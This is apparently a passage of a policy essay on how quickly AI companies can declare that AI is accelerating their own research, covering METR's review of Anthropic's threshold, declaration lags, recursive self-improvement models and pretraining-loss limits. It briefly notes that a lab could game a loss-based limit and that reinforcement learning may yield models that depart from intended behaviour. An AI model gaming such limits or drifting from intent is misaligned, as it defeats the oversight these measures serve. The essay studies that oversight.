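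Anthropic's private central estimate of the speedup had been just under two since the summer. Its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, put the speedup at at least 1.5 in late September and later at about 1.7. These figures are compatible with the private estimate, since "at least 1.5" is a lower bound and the private report may have used other indicators. But readers who saw only the system cards would have thought that Anthropic was still approaching two, and the order in which the figures came out made the speedup look more recent than it may have been.

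According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The statement is a stronger public warning than "not yet", but companies have legal reasons to list risks generously in such a filing, so it does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's estimate had changed since August.

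The word "may" is important because an expected doubling is enough to meet the definition. If Anthropic had told investors that it expected progress to reach twice the old rate within months, it would arguably have been declaring that it had already crossed the threshold. It said only that this may happen, so it didn't make that declaration. The policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling has to be before Anthropic "expects" it, and with a best estimate of about 1.9, whether the threshold has been met could depend entirely on that likelihood.

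### METR's assessment of November 5

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, the company's own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

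The team also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. This date is useful because a model can start to help with research well before its public release, or without ever being released. It also let METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If 1.9 is the median and the errors above it are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is ln(2.8 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 1.96, or about 0.20. On that scale, 2 is only 0.05 above 1.9, so the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 40%.

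That calculation and the interval account only for uncertainty in each model's score. The method of analysis matters at least as much. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Pooling models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

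METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else for about 0.2. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

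METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back further acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. They address a serious concern that confidential information, such as a lab's best research methods, could help other developers move faster. But METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement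 "much more than would be ideal".

### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In its review of the August risk report, published the same day, METR wrote that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might plausibly have crossed the threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so Anthropic could have declared a crossing in August without saying that its models were dangerous.

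Cotra went further the next day, saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not taken part in the investigation or seen the unredacted report. She based her argument on METR's findings that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast.

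McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He is one of the two people who make the company's final decision on a risk assessment. Anthropic does not appear to have declared a crossing by December 5.

The case that the threshold has been crossed is strongest on the question of cause. METR's figure of 80% is easily a substantial part of the acceleration, and even half that share would arguably be enough.

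The main objection about cause comes from nostalgebraist, who attributes Anthropic's speedup to the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after it reached OpenAI. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody credited coding agents with the similar change in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. But it thinks AI has since become the main cause of the fast progress, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so. Outsiders who find nostalgebraist's account more natural therefore have little evidence against it beyond METR's word.

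It is less certain that progress had doubled. The best estimate of 1.9 is below two, and dprkay's alternative, a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, is lower still. METR also warned that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. The policy uses the fastest earlier pace that Anthropic sustained, not the average. If the company had once sustained a pace even 10% above METR's baseline, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7.

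The index may also not fully measure the "aggregate capabilities" that Anthropic's threshold concerns, because it mostly reflects well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. If progress on messier work has sped up less, the overall multiple is lower. The policy is unclear about whether the doubling has to happen at Anthropic or across the industry. If it means the industry, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would be well short of the threshold. Anthropic's own progress seems the more natural reading, because the company compares the new pace with what it has itself observed and is concerned with its own models.

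The final clause is harder to apply because Anthropic also wants the trend to seem likely to produce further acceleration, and a straight line at 1.9 times the old slope shows only a faster, constant pace. METR's failure to find bottlenecks and the rapid rise in the share of research that Claude leads both support that prospect. But the speedup may have come from a single improvement in training methods, which would not repeat.

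On the public evidence, the speedup is probably real and AI probably explains much of it, but the odds that it had reached twofold are close to even. Cotra's reading is reasonable if "about twice" is enough. If Anthropic has to show that progress is at least twice as fast as in its fastest earlier period, "may imminently meet" is defensible, but it would have been more informative in August, when the company's private estimate was already just under two.

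### How long the lag was

If Anthropic did cross the threshold, the lag before a declaration depends on the crossing date. The table lists three possible dates, with the months from each to METR's findings, the closest thing so far to an outside declaration, and to December 5. The months to December 5 are the minimum lag for any declaration by Anthropic itself.

| Possible crossing date | Assumption | Months to METR's findings | Months to December 5, 2026 |
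|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The pace doubled all at once when the faster trend began | 13 | 14 |
| About May 2026 | The pace rose steadily from October 2025 | 6 | 7 |
| July 15, 2026 | The pace reached two only by the date that the August report covers | 4 | 5 |

The October date comes from fitting two straight lines to the scores, which assumes a sudden change. In the middle case, the pace rises at a constant rate from its old level and averages 1.9 times that level over the year to October 2026. It would then pass twice the old level after a little under seven months and reach 2.8 times that level by October 2026. With so few models, a gradual rise would be hard to distinguish from a sudden one.

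July 15 is the date on which Anthropic assessed its models for the risk report. METR did not find that anything changed that day, so the crossing could have come at any time before it. Anthropic's condition about cause is another reason to prefer a date later than October. If other factors explained much of the speedup in late 2025, progress may have been fast enough from the start without yet meeting that condition.

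The delays before and after July 15 also had different causes. A doubled slope takes about nine months to stand out from the noise, roughly the time from October to July, so even a company with full access to its own data could not have been sure much earlier. The next 16 weeks of delay were mostly procedural. Anthropic took 30 days to publish its report, METR's access ran for another 11 weeks, and METR's findings came out a week after that. METR did get scores for newer models during that time, and they strengthened the case for a lasting change. But Anthropic had already written in its private report that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two. If it had published that sentence on August 14, the public would have learned this twelve weeks sooner.

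## How much progress happens while a declaration is pending

A declaration lag is a length of time, but its cost depends on how far AI advances in that time. *Old-pace months* express this cost as the months that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If AI advances at a constant multiple *m* of the old pace, then

cost of a lag of *L* months = *mL* old-pace months.

If AI progress runs at twice its old pace, a four-month lag in declaring a milestone covers as much progress as eight months did before. Four months' worth would have happened during the lag even at the old pace, so the acceleration adds the other four.

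If faster research makes research faster still, the multiple rises during the lag. Suppose it starts at 2 on the crossing date and doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it is 2 · 2^(*t*/*T*), and adding up the progress over the whole lag gives

cost = (2*T* ÷ ln 2) · (2^(*L*/*T*) − 1).

The table shows how much progress happens while a declaration is pending in four cases, measured in months of progress at the old pace. In the last column, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before.

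| Lag in months | Pace stays at 2 | Pace doubles every 12 months | Pace doubles every 6 months | Doublings get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| 12 | 24 | 35 | 52 | 59 |
| 15 | 30 | 48 | 81 | 117 |
| 20 | 40 | 75 | 157 | no limit |

METR's findings came in November, roughly four months after July 15, 2026, when Anthropic may already have been past its threshold. NBER's average lag is seven months for peaks and fifteen months for troughs.

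A four-month wait allows between 8 and 10 months of progress at the old pace, whether or not the acceleration compounds. Over a year, compounding can more than double the progress made. A body that can declare a milestone within four months therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute about compounding first, but a slower one has to rely on an assumption about it.

Task lengths give a rough sense of scale. At the old rate, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months. Eight months of progress at that rate would slightly more than double it, 24 months would multiply it by about 11, and 52 months by about 170.

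Compounding also means that the most progress happens at the end of a lag. If the pace doubles every six months, the first month of waiting contains about 2 months of progress at the old pace, and the twelfth contains nearly 8.

In the last column, the doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 2.9 months and so on, which adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. The NBER took 21 months to announce the trough of March 1991, so a body that slow would declare the milestone after the whole process had ended. This is an idealisation, because nothing can double infinitely often. The sixth doubling would take one month and leave progress 128 times as fast as it was originally, while training a single new generation of models can take months. Real limits would slow the process well before that. But progress could still speed up greatly in under two years, and for the first eight months it would look almost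 the same as a steady six-month doubling.

### When a speedup feeds on itself

The columns differ in how much progress it takes to double the pace again. If the pace doubles every six months, the first doubling requires 17 months of progress at the old pace and the second requires 35. In the last column, the second requires only 24. If every doubling required the same amount of progress, each would take half as long as the one before, and all of them would fit within 12 months.

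Nine economists have modelled what determines this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to the research effort that finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three terms:

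strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms.

Above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the lab adds no staff or computing power. Below 1, AI can't sustain an acceleration alone, but it can still make progress faster. If the strength is 0.5, each gain leads to another half as large, then to one a quarter as large, and so on, which doubles the total. It follows from the paper's equations that if people and compute keep growing at their old rates, overall progress settles at

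progress multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − strength).

A strength of 0.5 therefore gives the constant pace of 2 in the first column. A strength of 0.75 would give a pace of 4, and at a strength of 1 the pace would never settle.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three terms. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%.

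They had almost no direct evidence on that last figure, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If productivity at Anthropic had since quadrupled, as its staff reported in March, the gain would be about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and it gives a strength of just under 0.6 and a progress multiple of about 2.3.

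This is fairly close to METR's measured 1.9, but the match may be a coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high and note that labour is only part of research effort. If a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, as Cotra's square-root rule implies, the gain is about 4% per point and the multiple settles at 1.4.

They also think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff reports are less clear. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 4 in March to about 12 in the autumn, while the company's index would have risen about 17 points at the pace METR measured. That is about 7% per point, no higher than before, although the two figures come from different kinds of survey. Even a small strengthening of the loop would matter,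 since a rise from about 8% per point to about 12% would take the multiple from 2 to 4.

### Returns, compute and the parts AI can't do

The estimate is sensitive to the return to research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that software had probably been improving faster than research effort had been growing, which puts the return above 1. If so, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would overcome diminishing returns, and fully automated research might produce far more capable systems within months, even on fixed hardware.

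Estimates of algorithmic progress vary enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the same 9% per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. However, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, tenfold algorithmic progress should have raised Anthropic's index by about 25 points a year. It rose by only 15.5 points a year before the speedup, so the lower estimate fits better.

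Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added three quantities to the return to research: the initial speedup from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and how quickly extra AI researchers working in parallel become less useful. They guessed about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. During a 12-month lag, at least 36 months of progress at the old pace would happen in the first case and at least 120 in the second. But their estimates start from full automation, and the twofold threshold may come well before that.

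Compute for experiments could be the tightest limit on progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the models. If they do, a lab with a fixed supply of chips can run fewer useful experiments each year.

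Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so they would be less useful if compute stopped growing. That may reflect what labs have been looking for. A lab that couldn't get more chips would have a stronger reason to find methods that work at small scale, and it could use AI to search for them. Eth and Davidson make the related point that more efficient algorithms can shorten experiments and training runs.

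Tasks that AI can't do may matter more as it gets better at the rest. Suppose a training process has two steps that use equal compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and improving the same step further can never raise the gain above a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of pattern to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the other step.

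*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. METR found some support for this when it paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas people continued to find improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' results came from a single run on one well-defined problem, and better models may find harder improvements.

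People often suggest that AI will find it hard to choose what to work on. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is still some evidence that research judgement is not a fixed barrier for AI.

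### What forecasters expected

Cotra thinks compounding is the reasonable default, because models should speed up researchers more as they improve. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case a 12-month lag would be longer than the time left before it arrives. But her own model includes diminishing returns, so the extrapolation holds only if labour uplift rises faster than it must to keep the pace at 2.

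Earlier forecasters thought compounding was much less likely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. A pace that starts at 2 and doubles every 12 months would meet that condition, because it averages 4.3 over two years, but a constant pace of 2 would not. So these forecasters thought the table's three compounding columns were unlikely to describe the next few years, although METR saw signs that some had understood the question differently.

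Forecasts of this kind have since turned out too low at least once. Both Greenblatt and the METR team that investigated Anthropic had expected a smaller speedup than METR measured. This is a good reason to give more weight to compounding than forecasters did in 2025. Those forecasters may still have been right about the next step, because a jump to about 2 is compatible with every column.

Two of the nine economists summarised the evidence in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They listed several ways an acceleration could fade, found overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later investigation found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, but the analysis behind that finding is largely redacted. For the next few months, a pace near 2, or rising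 slowly from it, seems most likely. A six-month doubling is less likely, but the evidence isn't good enough for anyone to plan as if it couldn't happen.

### Does a fast change give itself away?

One could argue that if AI progress became five times as fast, everyone would notice, so the lag before a declaration would shrink just when each month of delay mattered more.

This is right about the statistical part of the lag, since a larger shift stands out from the noise sooner. But outside review, deliberation and publication take calendar time that doesn't shrink when models improve faster. The table below uses the earlier example of a capability index with a new model every two months and 3 points of noise. It adds four months of procedure to each detection time, about as long as in Anthropic's case, and assumes a constant pace. Progress during the wait is measured in months of progress at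 the old pace.

| Progress multiple | Months to detect | Cost of detection | Cost of four months of procedure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

The amount of progress made while a declaration is pending is the same at three times the old pace as at twice the old pace, because quicker detection cancels out the faster progress. At higher multiples, procedural delay accounts for most of the total, and the total rises. If models also came out more often, detection would get quicker still, but at eight times the old pace, even instant detection would leave a delay in which 32 months' worth of progress at the old pace would happen.

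The two-month detection times are also optimistic, because two models are too few to distinguish a trend from a single jump. In April 2026, the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's score was obvious immediately, but it was unclear whether it was part of a trend, and the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that the model was probably an outlier. It took METR until November to make a public case that the faster pace had lasted, and it needed scores from unreleased models to do so.

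Something similar had happened with task lengths. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to between three and five in 2024. But that estimate came from only six data points, and METR did not adopt a faster figure until a 2026 update. There was therefore early evidence that the pace might have nearly doubled, but it was too weak to rely on.

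### Could AI speed up the review?

Outside reviews vary a good deal in length. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 within 29 days of the report's date, but METR's other reviews of the company took much longer. Much of the four months of procedure is therefore avoidable. Still, if progress sped up by a factor of 8, even a 29-day review would span nearly 8 months of progress at the old pace.

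The tools that speed up AI research could also speed up some of the evaluators' work, such as searching logs, rerunning analyses and looking for errors in a draft. Claude already reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That makes it useful as a fast first check, but it would have missed most of those bugs.

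Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the investigation, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. The work still took eleven weeks. METR's staff also had to conduct interviews and agree on how to interpret evidence that, as METR notes, often had several plausible readings. Anthropic then had to decide what to redact. AI can help prepare for these steps, but people still have to make the judgements and take responsibility for them.

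If AI makes half of a 16-week declaration procedure ten times as fast, the whole procedure takes about nine weeks. If the pace of progress has meanwhile doubled from 2 to 4, slightly more progress happens during those nine weeks than happened during the original 16. To keep that amount constant, the procedure's length has to halve each time the pace doubles, which gets harder as more of the remaining steps are ones that people do.

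Reviewers may also gain less from AI than the lab does. The lab can use its strongest unreleased models, while outsiders usually have only the public ones. If reviewers use the lab's model to check whether that model has sped up research, any blind spot in the model could affect both the research and the review. A competitor's model would be more independent, but a lab that redacts its methods to keep them from competitors is unlikely to let reviewers send its data to a competitor.

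### If the speedup levels off

Much less extra progress happens during the wait if the faster pace doesn't last. Suppose progress starts at twice the old pace and the excess halves every six months. A 12-month lag then covers about 18 months of progress at the old pace, only about 6 more than if progress had never sped up. By the end of the year, progress would be down to 1.25 times the old pace, so a declaration that the pace had doubled would already be out of date.

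AI progress could slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. A lab can increase that share quickly for a while, but not indefinitely. Political opposition could also slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic includes a stall among its scenarios and says a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but considers it unlikely because none of its capability measures has started to flatten.

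The table may also overstate the progress made while a declaration is pending if the acceleration is narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up work that a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics, well before it speeds up messier work. The figure of 24 old-pace months would then apply only to some abilities. How much this reduces the risk depends on which abilities are dangerous. Cyberattacks, for example, depend heavily on coding, which may be among the first kinds of work to speed up.

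Someone who considers compounding unlikely can reasonably accept a fairly long lag. If they give a 10% chance to the pace doubling every six months and a 90% chance to it staying constant at 2, they would expect 27 old-pace months of progress during a 12-month lag, compared with 24 if the pace were certain to stay constant. That average is a good guide if harm grows in proportion to progress, but not if the main danger is reaching a particular level of capability before the safeguards are ready, because then the 10% case could account for most of the risk.

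An early declaration can also be wrong. In April 2026, a body that used the later of Anthropic's two break points would have announced that progress was more than four times as fast as before. Seven months later, METR's best estimate was less than half that, slightly below the threshold of two. Waiting prevented a large error, but in the meantime there was as much progress as would have taken about 13 months at the old pace, and it was still unclear whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

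## Acting before the date is settled

Taking time to date a milestone accurately does no harm if the safeguards depend on a faster signal. Weather forecasters routinely separate the trigger for action from the final dating, and some US benefit programmes start paying without waiting for anyone to declare a recession. AI companies have begun to propose their own arrangements.

### A provisional alarm and a settled record

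The US National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane warning when it expects hurricane conditions on a stretch of coast. It aims to do so 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive, because those winds make outdoor preparations dangerous. After the season, its specialists review the measurements and settle each storm's official track and strength. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, the centre put its winds at 145 mph, or category 4 on a five-step scale. Instruments dropped from aircraft into later storms showed that forecasters had been underestimating winds near the surface, and in 2002 the centre raised Andrew to 165 mph and category 5. The ten-year delay did not affect people in the storm's path, because officials had ordered evacuations the day before it came ashore.

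Hurricane warnings require less evidence than the historical record does, so most of the coast under a typical warning never gets hurricane-force winds. Warnings can also be inadequate when a storm changes faster than forecasters expect. Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm to category 5 in about a day before it hit Acapulco in October 2023, and forecasts from the day before predicted that it would be much weaker at landfall.

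An AI equivalent would be a public finding that a milestone has plausibly been crossed. The duties would start at once, and the crossing date would be determined later. Anthropic's private risk report from August 2026 would have been enough to justify such a finding.

Climate scientists face a much longer lag. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dates the crossing of a warming level, such as 1.5 °C, to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds it. Averaging over 20 years removes El Niño and other natural swings, but nobody can confirm a crossing until about ten years afterwards. In 2024 the average temperature was more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels for the first time, but one year is not enough to confirm a crossing. In 2023 Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office and colleagues proposed estimating current warming without the ten-year wait, by averaging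 the past ten years of observations with forecasts for the next ten.

Half of that figure comes from climate models, which is tolerable because the planet warms by only a few tenths of a degree per decade. AI forecasts are much less reliable. An indicator that averaged six months of measured progress with six months of forecasts would depend heavily on who made the forecasts. Greenblatt's expected speedup for 2026 was 1.15 to 1.3, at least 0.6 below METR's 1.9, and that gap is larger than the one between 1.5 and 2.

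An automatic trigger is safest when the action it starts is easy to reverse. Sahm designed the unemployment rule to start government payments to households automatically once it signaled a recession. The payments would total 0.7% of GDP in the first year, and any later payments would depend on what happened to unemployment. Congress had not adopted the plan when the rule gave its false alarm in July 2024. If the plan had been in place, the government would have paid out about $200 billion when there was no recession, and it could hardly have recovered the money.

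The United States has automatic triggers for extended unemployment benefits. Under a permanent programme that dates from 1970, people who use up their regular benefits can get at least 13 more weeks if unemployment in their state is both high and rising. Under one test that states can choose to adopt, the unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

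Both parts of that test have caused problems. The required unemployment level is high enough that the trigger comes late, and Congress passed a separate emergency extension in June 2008, when national unemployment was still below 6%. The comparison with earlier years fails in a long slump. By the end of 2010, unemployment had been high for so long that it was no longer rising, and many states were about to lose the extra weeks although jobs were still scarce, so Congress let them look back a third year. A trigger for AI progress would have the same defect if its baseline moved, since a doubled pace would look normal after a year or two. Anthropic's definition avoids this by comparing the current pace with progress made without much help from AI.

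### How early an alarm has to be

Another way to allow for a lag is to place the alarm well below the level of capability at which the safeguards are needed. The distance has to cover everything that happens between crossing the alarm level and having the safeguards in place. If AI progresses at a constant multiple *m* of its old pace, then

margin = *m* × (declaration lag + months to install safeguards),

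measured in old-pace months. With a multiple of 2, a lag of eight months and six months to install the safeguards, the margin is 2 × 14, or 28 old-pace months. The table shows how it changes with the delays, and with a pace that starts at 2 and doubles every 12 months.

| Declaration lag in months | Months to install safeguards | Margin if the pace stays at 2 | Margin if the pace doubles every 12 months |
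|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 36 | 63 |
| 8 | 6 | 28 | 43 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 27 |
| 8 | 1 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Shortening installation by a month helps as much as shortening detection by a month, and is probably easier. A lab can build and test safeguards before it needs them, but it can collect statistics only as fast as it produces models. Cutting installation from six months to one reduces the margin from 28 old-pace months to 18, without any improvement in measurement.

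Anthropic's capability index used to rise by 15.5 points a year, so 28 months at the old pace equals about 36 points. An alarm set that far below the dangerous level will go off while the models still look fairly harmless, and people will be tempted to explain it away or move it.

The margin also assumes that the alarm is triggered by a level of capability. Lowering a threshold for the pace of progress, say from 2 to 1.5 times the earlier pace, gives much less protection. If the pace jumps straight to 2, it passes both thresholds on the same day. If it settles at 1.5, the change takes about twelve months to detect, given the noise assumed earlier, compared with eight for a doubling.

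An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy had a margin of this kind. Anthropic could deploy a model under its existing safeguards only if the model was far enough from the thresholds. Otherwise, it would upgrade the safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment at the same time. In May 2025 the company went further and switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It said only that it could no longer rule this out.

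This is the closest AI precedent for acting before a date is settled, and it worked because the safeguards were ready and the company could still sell the model. More expensive promises have been less durable. When Anthropic gave up its conditional pledge to stop training, a board member defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. A company can repeal a trigger it has imposed only on itself, and it has the most reason to do so when the trigger is about to take effect.

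### Acting on an expectation

A rule can also start a duty when someone expects a milestone, as Anthropic's definition does. To be usable, such a rule has to specify how likely the milestone must be, over what period, and who judges the likelihood. For example, a duty might begin when a named panel sees at least a 30% chance that progress over the next six months will average at least twice the baseline. Anyone could later score the panel's forecasts against what happened.

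Meteorologists have a simple way of choosing the percentage. If a precaution costs *C*, and would prevent a loss *L* if the event happens, it is worth taking when

probability of the event > *C* ÷ *L*.

A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the chance that it is needed is above 10%. The uncertainty in METR's scores implied a chance of about 40% that Anthropic's pace had passed 2. Central logs and outside review were therefore worth starting in November if they cost less than 40% of the loss they would prevent, which seems very likely. Halting all training is much harder to justify this way, because it costs far more and nobody agrees on the size of the loss it would prevent.

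Different duties can therefore begin at different probabilities, and the least burdensome can begin before a crossing is found to be more likely than not. The weakness of this approach is its reliance on forecasters. A company that will have to act at 30% has a reason to forecast 25%, and a single forecast of 25% is almost impossible to prove wrong. Independent forecasters would have less reason to understate the probability, but they have been wrong too, and their best-known errors in 2026 were forecasts that were too low.

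### Limits that a lab can read during training

A limit on something that a lab can measure while it trains a model would remove most of the lag. Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, or the closely related perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from the idea that much of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. On text that the model has not seen before,

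loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next),

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A lab can take this reading again and again during a training run. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A lab could therefore see a limit coming and stop short of it.

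With the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss is worth, so this ratio doesn't show how much faster capabilities improved. OpenAI could presumably see the faster fall as it happened, but the public learned of it nine months after it began. Quick measurement shortens the declaration lag only if someone publishes the results.

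The readings may also be less reliable than they look. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz relays philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He adds that loss is hard to compare across companies because it depends on how each lab divides text into tokens and on the data it chooses.

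Kaplan's reply on December 4 accepted the value of sharing loss data but found three faults with loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
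| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is more than half of the 36-point margin worked out above, and a lab watching only its pretraining loss would have missed that gain.

His other objections concern how labs would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model worse, with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining would also push labs to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments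 and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but subtler cases could be ambiguous, such as a lab that trains its models to predict several tokens at a time for its own reasons.

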